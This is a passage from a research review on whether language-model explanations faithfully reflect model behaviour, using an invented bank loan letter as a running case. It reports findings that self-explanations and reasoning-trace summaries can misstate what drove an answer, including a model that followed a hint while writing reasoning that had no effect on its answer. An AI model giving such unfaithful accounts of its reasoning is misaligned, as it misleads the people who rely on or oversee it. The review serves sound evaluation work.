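None of the studies discussed here carries out all these steps, though Mayne and colleagues come close to part of the test. They told Qwen 3 32B to answer as a general assistant, a professional (such as a physician) or a specialist (such as a cardiologist). The normalised gains were 27.4%, 29.9% and 26.3%, with no clear difference between them. But they changed the writer's role, not the reader's, and a cardiologist can write for a patient or a colleague.

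The concept changes are the same for every version of the explanation, so the results can serve as a shared evidence record. A checker can then apply the earlier scores for coverage and direction, and judge the applicant's letter by the bank's standard.

For the counterfactual test, every version should state a change that would have reversed the decision. "If you had owed half as much" can be tested, but "if you had owed less" cannot, because it gives no amount. The checker should count untestable statements separately from false ones, since versions for lay readers will probably contain more untestable statements.

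The prediction test makes the comparison easy because accuracy without an explanation is the same for all readers, so any difference in the gain must come from the texts. Versions of equal length would help separate the effect of the reader from the effect of brevity. But the test would need many cases. In the comparison of roles, the 95% intervals were about ±3.5 points, so a loss of two or three points for lay readers could easily go unnoticed.

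The last step checks whether naming the reader changes the decision. Suppose the invented bank's language model recommended refusal in 80 of 100 runs when the prompt named no reader, and in 60 of 100 when it requested an explanation for the applicant. Chance is not a plausible explanation for a difference that large, so the applicant's prospects would depend on who was going to read the explanation. A bank can prevent this by making the decision before it requests any explanation.

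### Training models to explain themselves

If self-explanations fail these tests, developers could try to train models to write better ones. The difficulty is that nobody has a collection of explanations known to be faithful. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used explanations that were at least likely to be faithful. They removed each word of a text in turn and measured its influence on the model's answer:

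$$I(w \mid x) = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x_{-w})$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer to text $x$, $p$ is the probability it assigns to that answer, and $x_{-w}$ is the text with word $w$ blacked out. The researchers used the most influential word to construct one-word explanations in three styles, then trained two sizes of Tulu 2, a model based on Llama 2, on these explanations. An explanation passed their test if removing or replacing the word changed the answer. The table shows the results for the larger model when it classified tweets as positive or negative.

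| Style | Example for "I hate waking up early" | Passed before training | Passed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the word | hate | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Black out the word | I ___ waking up early | 11.0% | 20.4% |
| Change the word | I love waking up early | 30.3% | 59.5% |

Training on one style also improved the others. A model trained only to name the most important word became better at blacking it out and at changing it. Transfer to new tasks was less reliable. When a model was trained to name words in tweets, its pass rate rose 7.2 points on sentence pairs and 4.4 points on news topics, but training on the other two styles gave no consistent gain on new tasks. Training did not always help even on the trained task. For sentence pairs, the larger model's pass rate for changing the word fell from 24.3% to 19.2%.

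The test leaves little room to improve on the pass rate of 25.5%, because in most of the tweets probably no one-word explanation could have passed. The training examples for that model contained the most influential word in each tweet, and blacking out that word changed the answer only 30.4% of the time. Since there are only two possible answers, if blacking out any single word changes the answer, blacking out the most influential one should too.

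The three styles differ in format, not in audience. All of them depend on finding the same word, whereas explanations for an applicant and a data scientist differ in vocabulary, detail and which information they include. The results give some reason to hope that training on a technical version would also improve the letter, but someone would have to test this. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and Doi and colleagues mixed in the model's original training instructions to stop it from forgetting other skills. A bank that rents a language model over the internet usually has neither the weights nor those instructions.

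### Summaries of a model's reasoning

Some chat products show users a summary of the model's reasoning trace, which is the text it wrote while working out its answer. The summary is in effect a version of the trace written for users. As with a letter and its SHAP table, the summary may misreport the trace, and the trace may misrepresent what drove the answer.

Outsiders often cannot read a model's full reasoning trace. Mayne and colleagues could measure how long the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 models had reasoned, but to compare traces with explanations, they used the open-weight Qwen 3 models, whose complete traces they could extract. For every Qwen 3 model they compared, the explanations addressed to the user gave a higher prediction gain than the raw traces. Traces averaged 722 words and explanations 135, so the predictors may have had trouble finding the important points in the traces.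 The models had also been explicitly asked to explain themselves in the explanations but not in the traces. These results suggest that a short text can be at least as informative about a model's behaviour as the full trace. However, the models wrote these explanations themselves, and a product's summaries may come from a different model.

Longer reasoning did not go with better explanations. For the eight GPT, Claude and Gemini models, the correlation between trace length and how much the explanation helped a predictor was slightly negative, between −0.06 and −0.02. Harder questions may explain this, since they could both lengthen the reasoning and make the answers harder to predict.

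The possible checks differ in what they require:

| Comparison | What the checker needs | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Summary with trace | Both texts for the same answer | The provider and auditors it gives access to; anyone, for an open-weight model |
| Trace with behaviour | The trace, and answers to altered questions | The same people |
| Summary with behaviour | The summary, and answers to altered questions | Anyone who can put enough questions to the product |

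A customer could therefore repeat the nurse experiment on a chat product by swapping the candidates' genders and checking whether the summaries mention gender. If the swap changed the answer and the summaries never mentioned gender, the summaries would be unfaithful. But the customer could not tell whether the trace had also left gender out or the summary had dropped it. The provider could find out by reading the traces, although it would first have to decide which steps a summary must keep, and it might leave that decision to another language model.

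Researchers without access to a provider's traces can summarise an open-weight model's traces for different readers and run all three comparisons. They would learn how much information their own summaries lose. Summaries in a commercial product may lose a different amount, since the product uses another model and other instructions.

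## Using language models as reviewers and judges

A bank that sends thousands of letters cannot have people check every one, so it will be tempted to use a language model. The model can work as a reviewer, which reads a draft before release and asks for corrections, as one does in XstrAI, or as a judge, which scores finished texts, usually to compare systems. A reviewer's mistake may leave one applicant with a worse letter, while a judge's may lead the bank to choose the wrong system for all its letters.

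In either role, what the language model can find depends on what it sees. A judge that sees only the invented letter to the applicant can check its grammar and tone. It cannot discover that income lowered the risk, and common sense will suggest that the letter is right. The material it needs depends on the question:

| Question | What the language model must see |
|---|---|
| Does the letter read well? | The letter |
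| Does the letter match the SHAP values? | The letter and the evidence record |
| Do the SHAP values match the model? | The SHAP values and the model's outputs for altered inputs |
| Did a step in a reasoning trace affect the answer? | The trace, and answers produced from before and after that step |

Explingo, a 2024 system that writes explanations from SHAP values, has a grader that mixes the first two questions. It scores accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness, but only accuracy and completeness require the SHAP values. Adding the four scores would let smooth writing make up for false statements. If each score ran from 0 to 4, the invented letter might get 1 for accuracy, 3 for completeness and 4 for each of the others, a total of 12. A clumsy but correct letter with 4, 4, 2 and 2 would also get 12.

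### A reviewer that sends drafts back

He and Martens built a loop that revises explanations until they match their SHAP values. It starts from the 100 explanations whose errors they had counted, 20 from each of five datasets. An older DeepSeek model wrote these in four separate runs, and He and Martens picked the worst run to leave room for improvement. The loop has up to four parts:

- The Evaluator extracts the claims, checks them against the SHAP table and reports which ones are wrong.
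- The Critic looks up the correct entries and tells the writer what to change.
- The Coherence Agent reads the text without the SHAP table and suggests ways to make it flow better.
- The Narrator, which has the SHAP table, rewrites the text.

The Narrator revises each text at most twice. Unless the Coherence Agent takes part, the loop stops as soon as the Evaluator finds no errors. The table shows how many of the 100 texts had a reported error when Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled every role. (The Evaluator's count at the start was 30, one fewer than in the initial test, because extraction varies between runs.)

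| Feedback to the Narrator | At the start | After one revision | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 30 | 6 | 3 |
| Evaluator, Critic | 30 | 13 | 9 |
| Evaluator, Critic without a language model | 30 | 10 | 8 |
| Evaluator, Critic, Coherence Agent | 30 | 20 | 28 |
| Evaluator, Critic without a language model, Coherence Agent | 30 | 22 | 25 |

With the Evaluator alone, sign agreement rose from 0.958 to 1.000 and rank agreement from 0.905 to 0.990. The loop also corrected most of the errors in which the text followed common sense instead of the SHAP table. For example, one starting text described a lack of family support as hurting a student's chances, although it helped them in the SHAP table.

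More explicit instructions helped weaker writers and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, but not Claude. With DeepSeek, 14 texts still had reported errors after two revisions when only the Evaluator gave feedback, compared with 5 when the Critic took part. In 10 of the 14, the feedback had identified an error without giving the correct entry. Claude could apparently find the correct entry in the SHAP table itself. Claude also revised well when it could choose the changes itself. In the football text with the vague adverbs, for example, it called possession the second most important factor and shots the third. The Critic discouraged such changes because it tended to ask only for sentences to be moved.

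Further revisions achieved little. He and Martens also let five language models revise up to nine times, using the version of the Critic that has no language model. Of the 500 final texts, 27 still had a reported error. He and Martens judged 23 of these to be extraction mistakes, so the Evaluator kept sending back for revision texts that were arguably correct. In the other four, the Critic's feedback called for an ordering that the text already followed. A bank should therefore pass a text to a person after two failed revisions.

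Explanations were harder to correct when they covered eight factors instead of four. GPT-5's final rank agreement fell from 0.968 to 0.829 and its sign agreement from 1.000 to 0.991, while DeepSeek's rank agreement fell only from 0.978 to 0.968. A reviewer that works well on short letters may therefore do worse on the data scientist's longer version.

The Coherence Agent did the most harm. It often suggested grouping the favourable factors together, which broke the SHAP order. With Claude, rank agreement fell from 0.905 to 0.860, although sign agreement still rose to 0.980. Much of the loss in rank agreement could be acceptable, because the bank's standard doesn't fix the order of factors. But the agent also sometimes suggested reversing a factor's direction so that the direction made more sense.

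One of the Coherence Agent's proposed edits introduced an error that no agreement score would detect. A text about a student with no absences said that perfect attendance "may signal other unmeasured factors". The agent proposed saying that the model "associates zero absences with other unmeasured risk factors". This reads better, but it turns a guess into a statement about the model that the SHAP table doesn't support. A bank that wants a language model to polish its letters should therefore check them against the record after the polishing is finished.

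The fall from 30 faulty texts to 3 is a fall in the errors the Evaluator reports, because the Evaluator both guides the revision and measures the result. If it misses an error, the text leaves the loop and counts as a success. For example, if 30 of 100 texts were faulty and the Evaluator missed three of them, those three would stay faulty even if the Narrator corrected the rest perfectly, and the loop would report no errors. To measure the real improvement, a bank needs a different extractor and some human readers.

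### High accuracy scores without any attribution

*From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used judges to find out what makes a good explanation. The study came from the same group as the placebo experiment and also concerned forecasts of household electricity use. Three language models wrote 660 explanations of forecasts by four models, using eight kinds of prompt. Some prompts included SHAP values, some LIME values, and some neither.

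GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 judged every text on four criteria, on a scale of 1 to 5. The method, G-Eval, combines the probabilities that a judge assigns to each score:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} i \cdot P(\text{score} = i)$$

If a judge gives a 70% probability to a score of 4 and 30% to a score of 3, the result is 3.7. The table shows the average scores, excluding one forecasting model that had no SHAP or LIME values.

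| Evidence given to the writer | Accuracy | Relevance to lay users | Relevance to experts | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.57 | 4.31 | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| SHAP | 4.53 | 4.32 | 3.97 | 4.30 |
| No attribution | 4.49 | 4.31 | 3.78 | 4.38 |

The "accuracy" score was meant to measure how faithful a text was to the attributions, including the direction and approximate size of each effect. But texts written without any attributions scored almost as high, and the difference was not statistically significant. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that language models accurately report whatever information they receive. A writer without SHAP values can still correctly copy the forecast, the inputs and the model's usual error, so the score seems to measure careful copying. A text with correct figures and invented reasons could therefore score well.

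Only the experts' criterion distinguished texts based on attributions from texts without them, and the difference was small. Both kinds of text scored the same on the lay criterion. If the invented bank chose its letters by a criterion like the lay one, it would not notice if the writing model stopped receiving the evidence record.

The lay score also depended on how well the forecasting model worked, averaging 4.53 for explanations of the best of the three models in the table and 4.12 for the worst. That is reasonable for a measure of usefulness, but faithfulness doesn't depend on how good the forecast is.

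The choice of writing model had the largest effect on the scores. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.66, GPT-4o 4.29 and Llama 3 8B 3.90. Part of this gap may come from self-preference, the bias towards a judge's own model family. DeepSeek-R1 judged its own texts, and GPT-4 judged those of a close relative, but Llama had no relative among the judges. Lukassen and colleagues averaged the two judges' scores to reduce the bias, which evens out the advantage between DeepSeek and GPT but leaves Llama without one. (Llama was also by far the smallest of the three, so it may simply have written the worst texts.)

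They describe two other known biases. Judges tend to rank texts higher when they appear in certain positions, such as first or last. Presenting the texts in random order prevents this from favouring one system. Judges also tend to rate longer texts higher, which would distort any comparison between a short letter and a technical report. Lukassen and colleagues limited every text to 200 words. A bank cannot apply one limit across audiences, but it can restrict comparisons to letters of similar length.

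### Ratings of faithfulness in XAI-Arena

*XAI-Arena* asks a judge the harder question of whether an attribution matches the model. GPT-5.4 made 17,252 evaluations, each with ratings from 1 to 7 on eight criteria, including clarity, simplicity and faithfulness. It rated the output of five explanation methods:

- SHAP and LIME.
- DiCE, which lists changes to the input that would alter the prediction.
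- Partial dependence plots, which show how predictions change as one input varies.
- Permutation importance, which measures how much worse a model performs when the values of one input are shuffled.

The methods explained four types of model, from logistic regression to a neural network, on artificial data and three real datasets. GPT-5.4 rated each explanation four times, as a developer, a data scientist, a manager and an end user. The prompt described the reader and named the dataset, the type of model and the explanation method. For explanations of a single prediction, it also included that prediction and some of the inputs. One of its questions was "How closely does the explanation reflect the real reasoning of the ML model?"

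A judge cannot answer that question from the prompt, because the answer depends on how the model's output changes when the inputs change, and the prompt contains at most one output. The ratings must therefore have come from the other information in the prompt and from the judge's training.

For SHAP and LIME, *XAI-Arena* uses Spearman's correlation to compare the faithfulness ratings with technical measures. The correlation is 1 if two measures rank the explanations the same way and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

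| Technical measure | Correlation with rated faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Deletion | −0.127 |
| Stability of the ranking | 0.749 |
| Stability of the attribution values | 0.738 |
| Stability of the set of top factors | 0.664 |

The deletion measure here is the area under a curve of how far the output moves as inputs are removed, so a higher value is better. The correlation was close to zero and slightly negative, but it would have been positive if GPT-5.4 had rated the explanations that did well on this measure more highly. The result therefore provides no evidence that the ratings were right. It doesn't prove them wrong either, because deletion scores depend on the replacement values, and some predictions move further than others however good the explanation is.

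The strong correlation with stability is stranger. To see whether an explanation is stable, one has to compare it with explanations of slightly altered inputs, and GPT-5.4 saw one explanation at a time. Something visible in the prompt must have been associated with stability, and the obvious candidate is the name of the method. *XAI-Arena* acknowledges that SHAP was generally both more stable and more highly rated than LIME. In an invented example, this alone can produce a high correlation:

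| Explanation (invented) | Stability | Rated faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, first case | 0.90 | 5 |
| SHAP, second case | 0.95 | 5 |
| LIME, first case | 0.55 | 3 |
| LIME, second case | 0.60 | 3 |

The judge in this example gives every SHAP explanation a 5 and every LIME explanation a 3, so its scores don't reflect any differences between explanations from the same method. The correlation is still 0.89.

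Other results fit this account. The explanation method accounted for 87% of the variation in rated faithfulness, and SHAP scored 2.23 points higher than LIME on average. Explanations of logistic regression scored 0.81 points higher than those of the neural network. Someone with textbook knowledge of these methods and models might have given similar ratings without looking at the explanations. Ratings also rose on all eight criteria when a plot accompanied the text. Plotting the same values may make an explanation clearer, but it cannot make the values more faithful to the model.

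A judge that relies on a method's reputation can't tell a good SHAP explanation from a faulty one, and a bank needs to know about the particular explanation it has. This is a problem even if the reputation is deserved, as LIME's may be, since FinRegLab's researchers also found that LIME performed poorly on complex credit models. To test how much the name matters, the checker could swap the labels on some SHAP and LIME values and see whether the ratings follow the labels.

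### Why the reader should not affect the rating

Whether debt raised the invented applicant's risk depends on the bank's model, not on who reads the explanation. If one reader gives a text a 5 for faithfulness and another gives the same text a 4, at least one of them is wrong, or they are rating different things.

In *XAI-Arena*, GPT-5.4 rated identical explanations as more faithful in the role of a manager or developer than in the role of a data scientist or end user. The role accounted for only 7% of the variation, but it should not affect faithfulness ratings at all.

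The role instructions may have caused the problem. The end user's role is to want "a clear, simple explanation", while the data scientist's is to care whether the explanation matches the data and seems statistically reliable. When a judge is given one of these roles, the role's preferences may affect every rating. A checker can avoid this by describing the reader when asking about clarity and leaving the reader out when asking about faithfulness. If the judge then rates the applicant's version as less faithful than the data scientist's, the difference must come from the texts or the judge's response to their style, not from the role.

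Human ratings would not settle whether the judge was right. *XAI-Arena* reports a correlation of 0.693 between GPT-5.4's ratings and those of 48 people recruited online. The correlation is based on 32 pairs of averages, one for each of eight criteria applied to four text explanations of a single case. Some of the agreement may arise only because both GPT-5.4 and the people rated some criteria higher than others, for instance clarity higher than support in taking action, which would not show that they agreed about which explanation was better.

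On faithfulness alone, the correlation between GPT-5.4's and the participants' judgments was 0.80, but this was based on only four explanations. A random order of four items, without ties, reaches at least 0.80 one time in six. On how well the explanations supported action, the correlation was −0.89. Neither GPT-5.4 nor the participants had access to the model being explained, so even perfect agreement would have shown only that GPT-5.4 and people find the same explanations convincing.

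Agreement between judges is no better as evidence. When Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Small 4 repeated the text ratings, their faithfulness ratings correlated with GPT-5.4's at 0.71 and 0.57, but all three models may have learned the same opinion of SHAP. *XAI-Arena* recommends such ratings for screening large numbers of explanations, alongside human studies and technical measures. That seems reasonable for clarity, but screening for faithfulness with this judge would mostly select explanations from one method, which the bank could do without a judge.

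### Judging which reasoning steps mattered

A language model that chooses which steps of a reasoning trace to put in a summary also acts as a judge. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model can identify the important steps by reading them.

They first measured the actual importance of each step. They cut a trace off just before the step and had the model finish it 50 times, then did the same from just after the step. The step's importance, which they call its advantage, is the difference it makes:

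$$A(s, a) = P(\text{same answer} \mid s, a) - P(\text{same answer} \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the question and all the reasoning before the step, $a$ is the step, and "same answer" means the answer the original trace reached. In one geometry problem, two steps looked similar because both raised the possibility of an error. The first had no effect. The second identified a sign error in the position of a point and raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

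Du and colleagues studied traces by small Qwen3 models on 180 mathematics questions. They called a step consequential if they could be 95% sure that it changed the probability by more than 0.1. In the main test, only about 2% of steps were consequential. They then asked four language models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to rate the importance of every step. Because the measurements of importance contain random error, even a perfect judge could not get full marks, so Du and colleagues separately estimated the highest achievable score. Larger judges did better than chance, but the best one scored only a ninth of that maximum.

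Training the judges on measured examples helped, but mainly for traces that ended in a wrong answer. The table shows how many of the steps that the trained judges ranked in the top 0.5% were actually consequential.

| Final answer of the trace | Random choice | Trained judges | Estimated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | about 2% | 55–60% | about 61% |
| Right | about 2% | 8–16% | 72% |

The judges may have done well on wrong answers partly because of a shortcut. In these traces, the consequential step is often the one in which the model states its final answer, which is easy to recognise. When the judges had to pick the top 2% of steps, their precision fell to about half the limit. On right answers, they did poorly however few steps they picked.

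A summary that kept only the steps a judge considered important would therefore probably omit many steps that changed the answer. Frontier models might make better judges, and the results may differ outside mathematics. But Du and colleagues found little gain from larger models after training, which suggests that some of the necessary information isn't in the text.

Their measure can also miss steps that a summary should keep. A step can be essential to the argument and still have an advantage of zero if the model would have produced something equivalent anyway. Suppose the invented bank's language model noted the applicant's large debt in every run. Restarting before or after that note would make no difference, even though the debt might be the reason for the refusal. The bank would have to change the debt in the file to find out whether it was.

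A trace may also contain no consequential steps. Du and colleagues gave one model descriptions of personal conflicts and asked who was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of its traces contained at least one consequential step. When given a hint about the answer, the model followed it 95% of the time, and only 15% of its traces contained a consequential step. Most of the reasoning it wrote after the hint had no measurable effect on its answer, but a reader might mistake that reasoning for the reason the model gave the answer.

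### Testing a judge with seeded errors

None of these results means that a language model can't check explanations. The bank's letters can be compared with a record, which is a far easier task than guessing how a model works. But the bank should first measure how well its judge does this, using texts whose faults it knows. A seeded error is a mistake put into a text on purpose. The procedure has six steps:

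1. Collect texts for every audience that people have checked against the record. Include some with surprising attributions.
2. Copy each text and put one error into the copy. Cover every kind of error that the standard forbids, and keep the writing natural.
3. Choose a judge from a different model family than the writer and the reviewer. Give it the texts in random order, each with its record.
4. Count a catch only if the judge names the seeded error. Count a false alarm whenever it rejects a sound text.
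5. Repeat the test without the record, and again with a different reader named in the prompt.
6. Have people read a sample of the judge's decisions, including texts it passed.

The bank should report the results separately for each audience and kind of error. In a hypothetical test, it uses 100 faulty and 100 sound texts, half of them letters to applicants and half reports for data scientists. Each audience has ten faulty texts for each kind of error. The loan officers' notes would need a separate test.

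| Seeded error (invented test) | Caught in reports | Caught in letters |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed direction | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Missing main factor | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Misleading emphasis | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Invented reason | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Promise of a loan | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| All faulty texts | 48 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| False alarms on sound texts | 2 of 50 | 8 of 50 |

The judge catches 96% of the faulty reports but only 60% of the faulty letters. This difference is not visible in the overall figures, which are 78% of faulty texts caught and 10% of sound texts rejected. With 50 faulty texts per audience, the 95% intervals are about 87% to 99% for reports and 46% to 72% for letters, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The figures for single kinds of error are much less certain because each is based on ten texts.

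Testing the judge without the record shows how it reached its verdicts. If it still catches six of the ten reversed directions in the letters, compared with seven when it has the record, it must be relying largely on common sense. Common sense works when a letter claims that a high income counted against someone, but it would fail on the original invented letter, whose false claim about income sounds normal. The judge would appear to have the same fault if most of the eight false alarms were letters with surprising but correct attributions. If verdicts on the same texts change when the prompt names a different reader, the judge is measuring something besides faithfulness.

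The share of faulty texts in the test is 50%, but in practice it should be much lower. Suppose 5% of the bank's texts are faulty. Out of 1,000 texts for each audience, the bank could expect these results:

| Per 1,000 texts (invented case) | Reports | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty texts caught | 48 | 30 |
| Faulty texts missed | 2 | 20 |
| Sound texts rejected | 38 | 152 |
| Share of rejected texts that are faulty | 56% | 16% |

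For the letters, staff would have to read 182 rejected texts to find 30 faulty ones, and applicants would still receive 20 faulty letters. The bank could use this judge for the reports. For the letters, it would do better to extract the claims, have a program check them against the record for wrong directions and missing factors, and have people look for invented reasons and misleading emphasis.

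Even these figures may be optimistic, because errors inserted on purpose can be easier to spot than those a writing model makes. The bank should add real errors to the test as it finds them. People have to read some of the letters the judge passes to find the errors it misses, and a small sample may not be enough. Of the 818 letters that pass in this example, 20 are faulty. A random sample of 100 would contain two or three of them on average, but has about a 7% chance of containing none.

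## Testing what readers come to believe about the model

The invented bank's corrected letter gives the applicant's debts, missed payments and short credit history as the reasons for the refusal, and adds that her income and savings counted in her favour. All of this matches the model. The applicant may still conclude that the bank will lend to her once she has paid off her debts, or that her missed payments would have added just as much to the risk if she had owed less. The first belief may be false. The second is false, because with average debts her missed payments would have added 0.11 to the risk instead of 0.14. Comparing the letter with the evidence record cannot reveal either belief, so someone has to ask readers what they concluded.

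The usual method is to test simulatability, as in the prediction tests of self-explanations, but with people as the readers. The readers should come from the intended audience, which for the applicant's letter means people who have borrowed money but never trained a model. They should read letters about an invented applicant, because the test includes letters that the bank knows to be false and must not send to real customers.

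### Questions for the loan case

The table lists questions for people who have read a letter and imagine themselves as the applicant. As before, it assumes that replacing an input with an average value has the same effect as withholding it. It also assumes that the bank has rerun the model with a higher income and got the same estimate, because additional income above a certain level doesn't improve this model's estimate.

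| What the reader must do | Question (invented case) | Right answer | Likely answer after the faulty letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output for a new case | Another applicant has your income and is average in every other way. Is her risk score above or below the average of 20%? | Below (15%) | Above |
| Predict the effect of one change | Would a higher income have raised or lowered your risk score? | Neither (45%) | Lowered |
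| Predict the effect of one change | Would an average income have raised or lowered your risk score? | Raised (50%) | Lowered |
| Name what counted for and against | Did your income count for you or against you? | For | Against |
| Say when not to trust the model | One missed payment on your record is not yours. Can you rely on the score? | No | No |

The question about a higher income exposes the error in the faulty letter, which attributed the refusal to her income. A reader who believes the letter expects a pay rise to help, but in this model it would not. The question works only because the model's estimate levels off as income rises. If the estimate kept falling, "lowered" would be the right answer, and the reader would get full marks despite having a false belief about her actual income. The question about an average income works in both cases. Readers of the corrected letter may also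 get the higher-income question wrong, because they learn only that her actual income helped. Every question therefore needs "the letter doesn't tell me" as a possible answer.

The bank must take the right answers from the model. If it took them from the letter, it would be testing reading comprehension, and people who had understood the faulty letter perfectly would score 100%. The questions should also go beyond what the letter states outright. Asking whether the bank refused the loan, for example, wouldn't test what readers understand about the model.

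The bank should ask readers whether each of the five factors counted for or against the applicant, to find out what they infer about the factors a short letter omits. For the question about trust, it should show readers several files, some sound and some with a wrong entry or very unusual values, and ask which scores they would rely on. If all the files were faulty, a reader who distrusted every score would get full marks.

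Other audiences need the same core questions and a few of their own. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, observe that decision-makers want to know how a prediction would change under a feasible intervention, which a ranked list of factors does not show. A loan officer could be asked to predict the score if the debt were halved (0.29). A data scientist could be asked how far the score would fall if debt were average (0.18). Anyone who answers 0.15 to the second question has misread the SHAP value.

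### Controls and scoring

People can answer some of these questions with common sense alone. One group should therefore see only the applicant's file and the decision. A second group should also get an empty explanation, a text that resembles the letter in length and tone but gives no reasons: "We assessed your application with care. Our model considered all the information you gave us and compared it with that of many other applicants." If the second group is more confident than the first, the presence of a text must be the cause.

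A third group should read the faulty letter and a fourth the corrected one. If both groups give the same answers, the questions are too weak to detect a known error. The bank should assign people to groups at random and use many cases. Some cases should have surprising attributions, but not all, or readers would soon learn to answer the opposite of what they expected.

The score for an audience $a$ is the share of right answers $A_a$ with its version, minus the share with the empty explanation:

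$$\text{effect}_a = A_a(\text{version}) - A_a(\text{empty explanation})$$

The table shows invented results for groups of 100 readers who were asked whether her income counted for or against her. The remaining readers said they could not tell.

| Text (invented test) | Lay readers, right | Lay readers, wrong | Loan officers, right | Loan officers, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
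| Empty explanation | 20 | 52 | 50 | 26 |
| Faulty letter | 5 | 88 | 15 | 72 |
| Corrected letter | 82 | 8 | 91 | 4 |
| Loan officer's note | 74 | 12 | 93 | 3 |

A wrong answer is worse than no answer, so the bank should count the two separately. Before reading anything useful, about half of the lay readers believed that income had counted against the applicant. The faulty letter raised that share to 88 in 100.

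Lay readers got 82 right with their letter, and loan officers got 93 right with their note. But the text had a larger effect on lay readers (62 points against 43) because the officers already knew more. Giving each audience the other's text helps separate the effect of the text from that of the reader. Officers given the lay readers' letter did 9 points better than lay readers did with it, so most of the 11-point gap seems to come from differences between the readers. Lay readers did 8 points worse with the officers' note than with their own letter, which suggests that tailoring helped them. The margin of error on such differences is about 10 points, though, so the bank would need several hundred people per group to confirm either result.

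The choice of participants can make an explanation look better than it is. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) compares explanations based on rules, weights, or a mixture of both. Participants predicted an AI's output in 40 trials and changed an attribute's value in another 40, with cases balanced so that always giving the same answer would score 50%. The study excluded 300 people who failed a simple comprehension screening. This makes sense when comparing methods, but a bank cannot screen its applicants this way. When it tests an explanation, it should exclude participants who did not pay attention but keep those who tried and failed to understand.

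### Experiments with partly wrong explanations

Few experiments with people control how correct an explanation is. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did so in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, which asked 200 participants to predict whether a simulated AI would put charts of artificial data in class A or class B. The charts had no everyday meaning, so participants could not rely on common sense. Each chart had a highlighted region that the AI had supposedly used. The highlighting matched the true region exactly for one group and overlapped it by 85%, 70% or 55% for the other three. Participants made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without, and only the second set counted.

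People predicted less accurately when the highlighting had 70% or 55% overlap than when it was fully correct, but they did no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, so it does not show that small errors are harmless. Less correct explanations mainly reduced the number of people who predicted well, rather than making everyone slightly worse. Even with fully correct highlighting, only some participants did much better than chance. An average can hide this pattern, so a bank should also report how many readers ended up with a false belief.

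Some participants who predicted accurately still described the wrong pattern when Baer and colleagues asked them what the AI had used. Readers of a letter could therefore pass a prediction test and still misunderstand the reasons for the decision, so the bank should also ask them what counted for and against the applicant. The percentages from the experiment do not apply to letters, because it tested highlights that were slightly off target and included no error like presenting a helpful factor as a reason for refusal.

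Earlier experiments compared correct explanations with plainly wrong ones. Baer and colleagues describe a study by Morrison and colleagues in which people identified birds with an AI's help. Wrong explanations made people less accurate, especially non-experts, probably because experts can look at the bird and ignore the explanation. An applicant has no similar way to check a letter about a bank's model, so unfaithful letters would probably do at least as much harm. But Morrison and colleagues measured how well people identified birds, not what they believed about the AI.

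In an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues on architectural styles, people who had received wrong explanations also did worse when they later worked alone, apparently because they had learned something false about architecture. A reader of the invented faulty letter could likewise come to believe that her salary is too low for any bank, and stop applying.

Studies that compare existing explanation methods have found little connection between faithfulness scores and human understanding. Colin and colleagues had people predict an image classifier's output from highlighted images. They found no clear link between a method's faithfulness score and how well people predicted, and on some datasets people did worse with the more faithful methods. Baer and colleagues point out that the methods also differed in appearance and complexity, so the results do not isolate the effect of faithfulness. The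 results do suggest that a faithful explanation can be too complicated to use.

### Language models in place of readers

The placebo experiment on electricity forecasts described earlier was one of five by Lukassen and colleagues. No people took part in any of them. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the explanations and also played the role of a non-expert reader. The results can suggest what to test with people but cannot show how people would respond.

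The forecasts were for the weekly electricity use of a household near Paris. The two language models wrote 120 explanations of 60 forecasts and then made 2,730 judgements in five tasks. The table shows how often those judgements were right. The language models always had the inputs and the SHAP values, so the results measure what the prose added.

| Task | Without explanation | With explanation |
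|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far off the forecast was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Same task, with a placebo as a third condition | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict the effect of changing three inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after seeing five solved examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Judge whether a forecast is reliable, normal inputs | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Judge whether a forecast is reliable, unusual inputs | 30.0% | 15.0% |

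None of the differences in the first four tasks was statistically significant. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that good explanations are not necessarily useful. That is a fair warning, but these tasks give only weak evidence that the explanations had no effect. In the first task, the 95% interval includes effects ranging from a reduction of roughly half in the odds of a right answer to an increase of half.

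The task may also have been too hard for any explanation to help. The readers had to put each forecast's error into one of four size ranges. "Medium" was right for 29 of the 60 forecasts, so a reader who always chose it would have scored 48%, better than the language models did under any condition. The language models were told not to settle for a safe middle answer. The first two tasks used the same question, forecasts and explanations, yet accuracy with an explanation was 39.2% in one and 47.9% in the other. That gap between runs of the same condition is larger than any difference between conditions within either task.

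Estimating a forecast's error also doesn't test whether the reader understands the model. Someone could know exactly why the model predicted 175 kilowatt-hours without knowing how much the household went on to use. The third task is closer to simulatability, because readers had to say whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay about the same after changes to its three most influential inputs. The explanations may have helped slightly on this task, but the SHAP values already contained much of the same information.

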